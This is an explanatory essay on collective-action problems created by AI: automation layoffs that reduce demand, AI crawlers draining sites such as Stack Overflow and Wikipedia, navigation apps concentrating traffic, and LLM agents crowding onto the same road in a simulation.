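Workers can bargain with their own firm for severance pay, which makes layoffs more expensive, but the rival firms that lose sales have no part in those talks. An agreement between firms would include them, though each firm would prefer to stay out while the others cooperated. If four of the five firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 42% of tasks and earn 0.044 each, twice what they earn without an agreement. The fifth firm would still automate 63% and earn 0.081, more than the 0.061 it would earn if all five cooperated. Rivals also can't easily check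 how much of a firm's work AI does, and automation is hard to reverse, so a threat to retaliate later may not deter much.

The remaining remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes other firms. In the example, the tax is 0.35 × 4/5 = 0.28. A firm then saves 0.7, pays 0.28 in tax and loses 0.07 in sales, so it automates exactly 35%. Tax authorities would have to measure automation, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records. According to the paper, a tax in only one country could also push automation abroad.

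Who gains from the tax depends on how the government uses the money. If it returns the revenue to firms as a lump sum, each earns the full 0.061. If it doesn't, each firm pays 0.098 per task position and earns 0.037 less than before AI, which is worse for firms than having no tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend the revenue on helping laid-off workers, for example through retraining, which would also reduce the tax needed later. But only part of that money would come back to the firms as sales. The government may also need some of the revenue itself because, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, replacing workers can reduce payroll tax revenue.

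Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the result on basic income follows from the model's definition of it as something that can't affect automation. Santens argues that a basic income would give people time to retrain or wait for a better job, which would raise *η* and narrow the gap. That is possible, but Santens's main evidence, that Alaska's yearly payment to residents has not reduced overall employment, does not show that laid-off workers recover more of their income. The two sides disagree less about policy than Santens's title suggests, since the paper describes basic income as a complement to the tax and Santens would use taxes on automation to help pay for it.

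### A similar model with two stable outcomes

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) starts from the same loss of customers but arrives at an assurance problem. It models local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm can keep its full team to work alongside AI or replace part of it with AI. A firm with a full team earns more on each dollar of sales but has to pay salaries even when business is slow, so the team is worth keeping only if the local market is large enough.

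Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI and spends $60 on salaries, while an automated firm keeps 60 cents and spends $40. A full team earns the firm more when sales are above $100. If every firm keeps its team, the staff spend enough locally to bring each firm's sales to $105, and each firm earns $24. If all automate, sales fall to $95 and each earns $17. No firm gains by switching alone. A firm that automates while the others keep their teams earns $23 instead of $24, and one that rebuilds its team while the others stay automated earns $16 instead of $17.

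The remedy can therefore be temporary. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, until the automated firms' own teams are back. In the layoff model, by contrast, the tax has to last as long as laid-off workers lose income. Payments may not be enough on their own, because a firm that expects the market to shrink may automate even if it would rebuild its team when expecting growth. To tell which model is closer to reality, researchers would need to know whether firms would keep their staff if they were sure that others would.

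### How well the assumptions hold

The example assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. That is far too high for most industries. Customer support workers, for instance, buy very little customer support. If the share were 2%, the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to about one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the problem, because layoffs reduce spending everywhere. But if the losses are spread across the whole economy, a tax or agreement has to cover the whole economy too, and what happens to the money firms save matters more.

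In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, firms in the example would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%, so most of the gap would remain. The objection that owners spend their profits is stronger across the whole economy. Responding to a similar argument by the firm Citrini Research, the economic analyst Gerard MacDonell said that production creates income and that whoever receives it will probably spend it, according to Finviz. If owners spend their profits on other goods or invest them in data centres, demand may move to other industries instead of disappearing.

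Who those owners are also matters. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models a whole economy and finds that automation can either raise or lower consumption. It lowers consumption when ownership is concentrated and workers struggle to gain new skills, among other conditions, and raises it when ownership is broader and productivity grows faster. A rough comparison with data puts the US near the boundary between the two outcomes. However, local ownership may not help a region much. In Banerjee and Wang's model, automated firms, whoever owns them, send a larger share of each sales dollar to an outside AI supplier.

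The basic layoff model holds wages fixed, but firms would still automate too much if wages could fall. If the wage in the example dropped to 0.8, firms would automate 44% of tasks when 22% would be best for them. Lower wages make workers cheaper to employ but also leave them with less to spend.

The model's treatment of prices may be a more serious weakness. Firms in the basic model always sell the same quantity, so weaker demand only lowers prices. Customers benefit from lower prices, but the model counts only wages and profits, measured in money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this understates consumers' gains when AI raises output.

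Cheaper products can also protect jobs if customers buy more of them. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs and firms can expand. AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when demand responds weakly to price, but almost nothing when it responds strongly. People who lose their jobs find work again in this model, but they compete with AI for the same openings.

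### Evidence from 2026

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, because technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. An ordinary recession can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone would not be enough evidence. Their model also predicts that the problem will be worst in industries with many competing firms and the most capable AI. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies.

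Layoffs attributed to AI have grown quickly but are still few relative to the workforce. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts between January and November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). They gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of these cuts, up 160% on a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The cuts attributed to AI equal less than 0.1% of a workforce of more than 150 million. The figure counts announced cuts, and employers may cite AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

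The number of job cuts due to AI varies a lot from month to month. In November it was 20,992, more than 16 times October's total. The cuts now come from a wider range of employers, including insurers and makers of consumer products, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

There is no clear sign that these layoffs have reduced demand. Scripps News reported in *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) that employers had been expected to add 90,000 jobs that month, but that unemployment fell to 4%. One weak month could have many causes. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) states that companies making AI-related cuts reported record revenues, whereas one would expect revenues to fall if the layoffs were already losing them many customers. However, record revenues don't necessarily mean higher profits, and in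 the model most of the harm from a company's cuts falls on other companies.

The mechanism has therefore not been observed, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that AI has not yet displaced workers in large enough numbers, or fast enough, for the effect to show. To test it convincingly, researchers would have to look beyond the companies that automate. For example, they could compare similar shops in different towns and see whether sales and profits fell more where other local employers had replaced more of their staff with AI.

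## AI and the open web: using up a shared source of knowledge

Firms that replace staff with AI may weaken demand for their own products. AI companies may also be reducing the supply of public web pages that they depend on to train their models and answer questions.

An AI company collects web pages with a crawler, a program that visits websites and copies what it finds. Users can then get answers from a chatbot or search engine without visiting the sites the answers came from. Those sites have fewer readers, so they earn less from advertising or donations and gain fewer contributors. Their owners may respond by blocking crawlers, including those of archives and researchers. People and future models then have fewer new pages to learn from.

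Each choice is reasonable for the person or company making it. A programmer with a bug may get help faster from a chatbot, whatever other programmers do. An AI company that stopped crawling a site would lose access to its pages and do little to help the site, because rivals would keep crawling it. If the pages lost to the public are worth more in total than the time and money people save, this is a social dilemma. That condition is hard to check, and most studies measure only the fall in activity. Many people who added to the public record also never thought of themselves as contributors. They asked questions in public because they needed help, and the record was a by-product.

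### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022 when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. To separate ChatGPT's effect from this decline, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two covered mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly. The other two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is officially unavailable.

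Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison sites from the change at Stack Overflow. In the model, the logarithm of a site's weekly posts is the sum of three terms:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + *β* × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT)

The site effect accounts for lasting differences in size between sites, and the week effect accounts for holidays and other events that affect every site. The coefficient *β* is the estimated effect of ChatGPT after these adjustments.

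Within six months of ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about a third, to 40,000. Relative to the comparison sites, the fall was about 25%. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too. Another event that affected only Stack Overflow at the same time could have distorted the estimate. But posts tended to fall most for the most widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had the most training data, which is consistent with ChatGPT causing the decline. Both experts and beginners posted less, and readers' votes showed little change in the quality of posts.

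The decline has since gone much further, according to figures in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

These counts have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the later fall AI caused. Stack Overflow also had a reputation for hostile moderation. In one sample of 968 posts from new users, 49% met obstacles such as being closed or getting no reply. But this problem was well known when the site still received over a million questions a year, so it does not easily explain such a sudden collapse.

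People may now take only their easy questions to a chatbot. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI classifier to sort a sample of Python programming questions by difficulty. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had fallen from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones had risen from 15% to 54%. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a similar result by Sharma and Li. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

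If the whole site followed the Python pattern, advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. Their share rose because easier questions fell even faster.

Programmers may also be sharing less elsewhere. *Coding Alone?* found that developers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub had become less closely linked to their participation in public discussion and review. AI assistance is a plausible cause, but the study did not establish this.

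### Wikipedia's readers and its bots

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were down roughly 8% on a year earlier, according to the Pew Research Center. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reported that the Foundation attributes the fall to chatbots and search summaries. But the 8% figure does not measure the effect of AI, because readers may be leaving for other reasons and the Foundation has changed how it detects bots, which makes exact comparisons over time unreliable. A 2026 essay in The Signpost, the newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025 and questions whether AI summaries explain it, attributing it instead to a deeper generational change.

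The evidence is better for one cause, Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers shown above the usual links. Google began showing them to all US users by default in May 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German and French versions of the same articles, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet made the change. By the end of 2024, visits to the English articles from search engines had fallen by about 5% relative to the others, or about 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, so if the whole effect came from US readers, they made 12% to 14% fewer visits from search. However, Google also introduced the feature in other countries during this period. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern,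 2026) reported that Google disputes the way the study counts referrals.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem of comparing countries by running a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the US to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches where Google would have shown an AI Overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search without it and 0.38 with it, a reduction of 38%. People who saw the AI answers were no more satisfied with their searches. All the participants used desktop computers and had volunteered for a paid study, so the figure may differ for other people.

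These two studies show that AI summaries reduce visits to sites, but they don't show that fewer people contribute as a result. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27, Wikipedia has 1.5 billion monthly readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors, or about 5,100 donors and 180 editors for every million readers. Someone who wants a single fact is probably less likely than most readers to donate or edit, so Wikipedia may lose fewer donors and editors than that for each million visitors it loses to AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier work on ChatGPT's launch that found a clear loss of readers for the most exposed articles but weaker evidence of reduced editing.

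Losing visits hurts commercial sites more directly. According to PPC Land, a German digital publisher owned by Bauer Media Group announced its closure in April 2026, with the loss of 160 jobs, and named AI Overviews as one of three pressures.

While human visits have fallen, bots have become a significant cost. They produced more than 88 billion Wikipedia page views in 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* puts their share at 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which nearby servers can store, but crawlers visit everything, including obscure pages that the main data centre has to supply. Demand has grown since the beginning of 2024, especially for Wikimedia's 144 million images, videos and other files, according to Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia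 projects*.

Not all of these bots are run for AI companies, and some are made to look like human visitors. Smaller institutions have the same problem. According to GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, some museums, libraries and archives reported in late 2024 that bots collecting AI training data were straining their servers and sometimes breaking them.

### Sites close their doors

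Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 web domains behind three public collections of AI training text, using archived copies from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain as restricted if it completely blocked at least one crawler run by any of five AI companies or two archiving organisations. In a year, the share of the collections' text that came from restricted domains rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. For news sites, it reached nearly 45%.

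AI's role is clearer here than in the traffic figures. The rise in restrictions began just after OpenAI and Google published names for their AI crawlers, and many of the new rules list those crawlers by name. The restrictions also affected archives and researchers. On the largest sites in one collection, owners had closed 25.9% of the text to OpenAI, 13.3% to Common Crawl (a non-profit whose copies of the web serve both researchers and AI companies), and 3.2% to the Internet Archive.

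A more recent study of a broader set of sites, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), reports that 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025. This figure counts websites rather than text, so it does not mean that restrictions have eased since 2024. Only about 6% of the sites blocked crawlers that fetch pages in response to a chatbot user's request, and the share blocking Google's search crawler has been stable since 2023. Many site owners seem willing to allow crawlers that might bring them visitors.

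The restrictions may also leave AI developers with a less reliable mix of pages. Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, according to earlier research summarized in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). A developer that respects the restrictions would therefore collect a higher proportion of misinformation, unless it filtered out the false material or paid for better sources.

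### Attempts to agree on rules

The robots.txt file has no legal force of its own and works only if every crawler's operator chooses to obey it. Site owners can see in their server logs when a crawler breaks the rules under its own name, but a crawler posing as an ordinary visitor is much harder to catch. Tests on researchers' own servers found that obedience varies between types of bot. Robots.txt does fairly well on one of the conditions that Ostrom found in long-lived commons, because each owner can fit the rules to the site, but it provides no penalties and no way to settle disputes.

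Some site owners therefore block crawlers' requests at the server. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 24.8% of reputable news sites appeared to block Anthropic's crawler this way. Blocking doesn't require the crawler's cooperation, but it works only if the server recognises the crawler.

New standards aim to let site owners say more precisely how they want their pages used. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for other sites, has introduced a line for robots.txt where owners can state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, so an owner could allow search engines but refuse training. This makes the rule clearer, which is part of what Ostrom's fishers needed, but it also makes breaches harder to detect. The owner can see that a crawler took a page, but only the AI company knows whether it later trained a model on it.

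Charging for each visit relies less on trust. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that answers a crawler's request with a price, and the crawler either pays or doesn't get the page. The system satisfies Ostrom's condition that those who benefit more should bear more of the costs. It still has to recognise crawlers, and it can't recover pages that someone has already copied elsewhere. It could also shut out researchers who can't pay, unless site owners let them in free. AI companies have little say in the price, although they can refuse to pay it.

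The Wikimedia Foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down certain scrapers, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free under its licence, but companies still have a reason to pay because the Foundation can sell them fast and reliable access. Slowing down heavy users resembles the mild first penalties in Ostrom's list.

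A collective licence would let many publishers bargain together. An AI company can do without one small site but not without thousands, so a group can ask for more than its members could separately. The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, uses this approach, as songwriters have long done to collect royalties. Members have a say in the terms, in line with Ostrom's conditions. But a large publisher may do better with a private deal, and some news sites already block every well-known AI crawler except the one run by a company that pays them. Auditors would also need access to training data to detect cheating. And because competitors would be setting a price together, the group may need the government's permission, which relates to Ostrom's condition that a group have the right to make its own rules.

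Courts can force an AI company to reveal what it copied and impose penalties that no standard can. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had used Reddit's content for training without authorisation. In a separate case that month, a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Lawsuits are far from the quick, cheap and local dispute settlement in Ostrom's list, and few owners of small sites could afford one.

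### Does AI use knowledge up?

The comparison with Hardin's pasture is imperfect because reading a page does not use it up. Stack Overflow still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 5 billion people consume its content in some form, more than three times the number who visit its sites. By that measure, AI and search engines spread knowledge more widely than the sites do alone. Crawlers use up server capacity, but the knowledge itself can run short only if people stop producing and updating it, which makes the problem closer to the one Olson described for public goods.

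A fall in questions may also be harmless where the old answers are still good, since repeated questions about the same error message help nobody. Coding models have kept improving while new questions on Stack Overflow have nearly stopped, so the shortage of training data that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues feared has not held the models back so far. The researchers also pointed out that companies can learn from users' conversations with chatbots, but those conversations belong to the companies, so outsiders and rival developers can't learn from them as they could from a public forum.

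Licensing can restore the incentive to produce knowledge when the producers do it for money. Suppose a reference site costs $450 a month to run and earns $10 for every 1,000 visits. With 50,000 visits a month, it earns $500 and stays open. If AI answers take 38% of those visits, it earns $310 and closes, even if its pages are worth far more than $450 to readers and AI companies together. Licence fees of $140 a month would keep it open. Ten AI companies could pay $14 each, but if they can all copy the pages anyway, each has reason to let the others pay, so the site has to be able to block companies that don't.

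Data licensing is still a small source of revenue for at least one large seller. Reddit earned $36 million from it in a recent quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising, according to PPC Land.

Payments to a platform may make little difference to its volunteers. OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content, yet the number of new questions fell by nearly three-quarters the following year. The deal brought in money for Stack Overflow but gave programmers no new reason to ask questions in public. Wikipedia has a better chance of benefiting, because licence income can pay for servers and tools that volunteers use, but it still needs people to visit and edit. The Foundation therefore aims to turn more of its casual readers into editors and to find new ways to reach people who no longer arrive from Google.

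## Navigation apps and city traffic

Each car on a busy road delays the cars around it. Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze generally recommend the fastest route for the driver who asks, regardless of how much it delays other people. Google Maps uses AI to predict traffic from users' live data and governments' historical data, as Wang (2026) explains in *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*. Better predictions help a driver avoid a jam, but drivers across a city could still lose a lot of time even if they all had perfect forecasts.

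### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the ratio of average travel time in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible average. It was 1.2 in the earlier example of a detour and a short road, but it can be higher. Suppose 100 drivers choose between one road that always takes 60 minutes and a second that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. They all take the second road, and the trip takes 60 minutes. If they split evenly, the second road would take 30 minutes and the average would be 45, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

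An even split is best because each car on the second road adds 0.6 minutes to every other trip there. When 50 cars are using that road, one more driver spends about 30 minutes on it and adds 30 minutes in total to the other drivers' trips. The sum equals the 60 minutes the driver would spend on the first road, so any further car on the second road increases the group's total travel time.

*When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) traces the two-road example to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A ratio of 4/3 is also the worst possible for any road network if travel times rise linearly with traffic. If they rise more steeply as roads fill up, the ratio can in theory be much higher.

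Adding a road can be just as wasteful. Suppose a city has two routes, each made up of one road that always takes 60 minutes and one that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. Drivers split evenly and need 90 minutes. If the city then links the two variable roads with an instant shortcut, every driver takes both variable roads and needs 120 minutes. This is Braess's paradox. An app that reveals a shortcut few drivers knew about may have the same effect as a new road.

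The waste depends on how busy the roads are. With 50 drivers or fewer in the two-road example, everyone should take the second road anyway, so there is no waste. With 200 drivers, half take each road and everyone needs 60 minutes, while the best split would average 52.5 minutes, so the ratio is down to 1.14.

Estimates for real cities are mostly well below 4/3. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues calculated a ratio of about 1.005 for typical traffic in a standard model of Sioux Falls. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used data on thousands of students' journeys in Singapore to estimate a ratio of 1.11 to 1.22, which Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues treat as an upper limit. Even at 1.22, perfect coordination would shorten the average trip by only 18%. But a ratio near 1 can also occur on very crowded roads, when every route is so full that redirecting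 cars would save little time.

### What happens as more drivers follow an app

These calculations assume that drivers already know the fastest route. Without an app, many don't, and their different guesses spread them over more roads. An app can help by correcting their mistakes or do harm by sending them all the same way.

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated both effects for the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used GPS records of private cars to estimate where people travel, and requested routes from six services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and three versions of TomTom. In each simulation, a randomly chosen share of drivers followed one service's routes, while the others took a randomly altered version of the fastest route, to imitate people's imperfect knowledge. They raised the share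 from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and ran the simulation ten times at each step.

They measured route diversity by counting the road segments that at least one car used. As more drivers followed the service, this count first rose by about 1% at most, then fell. The table compares a city where everyone uses the service with one where nobody does. Main roads here are highways and other high-capacity roads, which make up only about 6% of each network.

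| City | Fall in route diversity | Main roads' share of CO₂ emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | from 18% to 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | from 10% to 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | from 26% to 34% |

Concentration did not always increase total emissions. In light traffic, emissions mostly fell as more drivers followed a service. In heavy traffic, Florence's emissions were lowest when 70–80% of drivers used a service, and higher use reversed part of the reduction. In Milan, emissions kept falling as more drivers used Google Maps or the TomTom services, and were 19–22% lower at full use. Rome had the worst results. Its emissions fell by only about 3% on average at the best level of use for each service, and four of the six services raised them 0.5–9% above the level without any app as use grew. A TomTom service designed to save fuel followed much the same pattern as the others.

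Cornacchia and colleagues then repeated the test on an artificial grid of identical streets. When all cars shared one origin and destination, emissions kept falling even as the cars converged on fewer streets. The benefit levelled off only when a second stream of traffic crossed the first. This suggests that concentrating traffic does harm mainly where it overloads junctions shared by different streams.

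Competition between apps may not spread drivers out much. The routes that different services recommended for the same trip overlapped by 76% on average, and simulations in which drivers used a mix of services gave similar results. This is a form of algorithmic monoculture, even though the companies develop their products separately.

The simulations' main weakness is that the services could not respond to the jams they caused. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the recommendations reflected typical traffic. A real app would divert some drivers once a queue formed. Cornacchia and colleagues expect this feedback to make concentration worse, but it could also spread drivers out. The results also depend on how people without an app really choose their routes, though the findings held for three amounts of random variation.

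### Leonia closes its streets

Live data can also send drivers onto side streets, which may be faster when a highway is jammed. The best-known case is Leonia, New Jersey, a small borough near the George Washington Bridge into New York. Apps regularly sent thousands of cars a day into the borough, which had 18 police officers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). Some residents could not get out of their driveways, according to *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues). In October 2024, drivers following Google Maps around a highway queue caused similar jams in Italian mountain villages.

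The price of anarchy measures only travel time, so it leaves out much of this harm. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists other problems caused by sending traffic through residential areas, including noise, road repairs, danger outside schools and jams that block access to hospitals. Residents face these problems whether or not they drive.

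In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, closed 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour. Traffic eased, but shops complained of losing customers (Brazeal, 2018, *Roads for Residents Only*). A state judge later struck down the ban because the borough lacked permission from the state transport department (Associated Press, *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*). Leonia's attorney said the borough had never enforced the ban, and the judge told Leonia to inform apps such as Waze that the streets were open (News 12 New Jersey, *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*). The ban may therefore have worked largely by changing what the apps recommended.

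### Google's trial in ten cities

Google has tested whether a navigation app can reduce congestion by changing the routes it recommends. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month trial in ten major US cities, with results published in *Nature Cities*. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 road segments that were often congested. On treatment days, the Google Maps algorithm penalized these segments when it compared routes, and recommended a way around them if the alternative took a similar time and used similar types of road. On the other days, it worked as usual. The trial changed the recommendation for fewer than 2% of trips.

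The extra cost works like a toll that affects route choice but that nobody pays. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) provides some theoretical support for adding costs to roads. It shows that they can eliminate the waste in Pigou's two-road example. For any two parallel roads where travel times rise linearly with traffic, they can lower the worst possible ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19.

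In the trial, speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2% and estimated fuel consumption fell by 0.5–1%. Across all the affected segments, including those that took the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. In Atlanta, for example, cars moved from the central highway to a larger number of roads, mostly around the edge of the city.

Companies often test a change to an app on randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. That comparison would have been misleading here, because drivers who leave a crowded road make it faster for those who stay. Suppose all 100 drivers in the two-road example are on the second road and an app sends 10 of them to the first. Those 10 still need 60 minutes, but the other 90 now need only 54. Nobody is slower than before, and the average has fallen from 60 minutes to 54.6, but comparing the two groups would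 make the change appear to add six minutes to a trip.

Google therefore applied the change to a whole city at once and compared treatment days with ordinary days. This comparison includes the benefit to drivers who stay on the main road, even if they use another app or none. Alternating treatment and ordinary days also makes it less likely that seasonal or economic changes explain the result.

The design is less informative about the long run, because drivers had little chance to adapt to a change that came and went. If the highway were always a little faster, some people who now avoid it might come back. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which giving everyone information about congestion made traffic less efficient at first but more efficient once participants had adjusted.

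The measured gains are small. On a 30-minute trip made entirely on affected roads, a 0.35% increase in speed saves about six seconds. Since so few trips changed, a larger programme might achieve more, but further diversions could be harder if the trips with good alternatives are diverted first. Arora and Kreidieh, who both work for Google, estimate that the change could save thousands of tons of greenhouse gases per city each year. Independent researchers would struggle to repeat the trial, because they would need control of a widely used app.

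### Why it takes a large platform

An app's developer has less reason to reduce congestion if most of the benefit goes to people who don't use the app. Suppose one app serves half of the drivers in the two-road example and minimises its own users' average travel time, while the other 50 drivers always take the second road. The app achieves this by sending 25 of its users to the first road, which reduces the travel time on the second road to 45 minutes. The app's users save 7.5 minutes on average, while the other drivers save 15. Drivers therefore have a reason to leave the app for one that never diverts them.

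If several apps of equal size share all the drivers, and each looks after only its own users, the results are as follows:

| Number of apps | Drivers on the second road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 67% | 46.7 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 51.7 minutes |
| 10 | 91% | 55.0 minutes |
| Very many | almost 100% | almost 60 minutes |

The operator of a dominant app takes into account most of the delay that its recommendations cause, because its own users bear that delay, whereas the operator of a small app can ignore most of it. Similarly, a monopolist in the layoff model automates at the best rate because it bears the whole loss of sales.

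Even a dominant app needs drivers to follow its advice. If they ignored any recommendation that made their trip more than five minutes longer, a single app serving everyone could send only about 8 of the 100 drivers to the first road, and the average trip would take more than 55 minutes. Google suggested alternatives with similar travel times, which probably made drivers more willing to comply but also limited how much traffic the trial could move.

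Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, study rival apps whose users accept a small loss of time. In their example, a Braess-style network with three routes, travel times can fall when drivers tolerate larger losses, but can still be longer than the best possible times and those one app could achieve by coordinating all the drivers. The model assumes that drivers never change apps, so it leaves out the risk that an app loses users by diverting them.

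### Who should decide

Google's trial diverted some drivers to benefit others. Arora and Kreidieh do not mention asking drivers for consent, and they give no figure for the time the diverted drivers lost. Cornacchia and colleagues argue that large experiments on real roads would require explicit consent. An opt-out would respect drivers' wishes, but it could undermine the scheme because those who opted out would still benefit from the faster roads.

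Drivers can share the burden more fairly by taking turns. If the app in the two-road example served everyone and sent each driver to the first road every other day, each would average 45 minutes instead of 60. People who live beside the roads that take the extra traffic can't take turns in the same way. In Google's trial, traffic on those roads kept moving well, but speed is a poor measure of noise or safety for the people who live there.

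Cities can do some things without a platform's help, for example charge tolls on crowded roads. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) reports that carefully chosen speed limits on main roads can also spread drivers over more routes without making travel less efficient. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that cities simulate traffic with and without apps, then ask providers to address specific problems, such as extra cars near schools and hospitals.

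There is a good case for letting a public authority set the aims and limits of rerouting while the platform carries it out. The platform has the data and the users, but no mandate to decide which neighbourhoods should take more traffic. The authority could decide which streets are off limits and how much the platform may delay a driver to benefit others, and have independent researchers check the results. The authority would need to cover the whole area affected, because a town that acts alone, as Leonia did, may push the traffic onto its neighbours. A city would also need some way to make the platform cooperate, because it can't run such a scheme without Google or a similarly large app, while Google can run one alone.

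## AI agents that avoid the empty road

A navigation app recommends a route and leaves the decision to the driver, but an AI agent that plans a trip or books a charging slot decides for its user. If many people's agents run on the same model, they may react to the same news in the same way and crowd into the same place. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found that adding a single sentence could cause this crowding.

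### Four traffic reports

In the experiment, 50 agents, each a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads every simulated morning. A road used by a share *p* of the agents took 20 + 80*p* minutes, so the average trip took 60 + 160(*p* − 1/2)² minutes. An even split gives the best possible average, 60 minutes. A 60:40 split adds only 1.6 minutes to that, but a 96:4 split adds about 34.

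Selfish drivers should do no harm in this congestion problem. If 25 agents use each road, an agent that switches becomes the 26th on the other road and needs 61.6 minutes instead of 60. The even split is therefore both an equilibrium and the best outcome. Drivers waste time only if they fail to reach it, whereas in Pigou's example they waste time even at equilibrium.

The agents knew these rules and their own travel times from the last five days, but could not communicate. They were instructed to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues tested four versions of the daily traffic broadcast, with ten runs of 60 days each.

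| Broadcast | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | About two-thirds changed roads each day |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 minutes | Split fairly evenly |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

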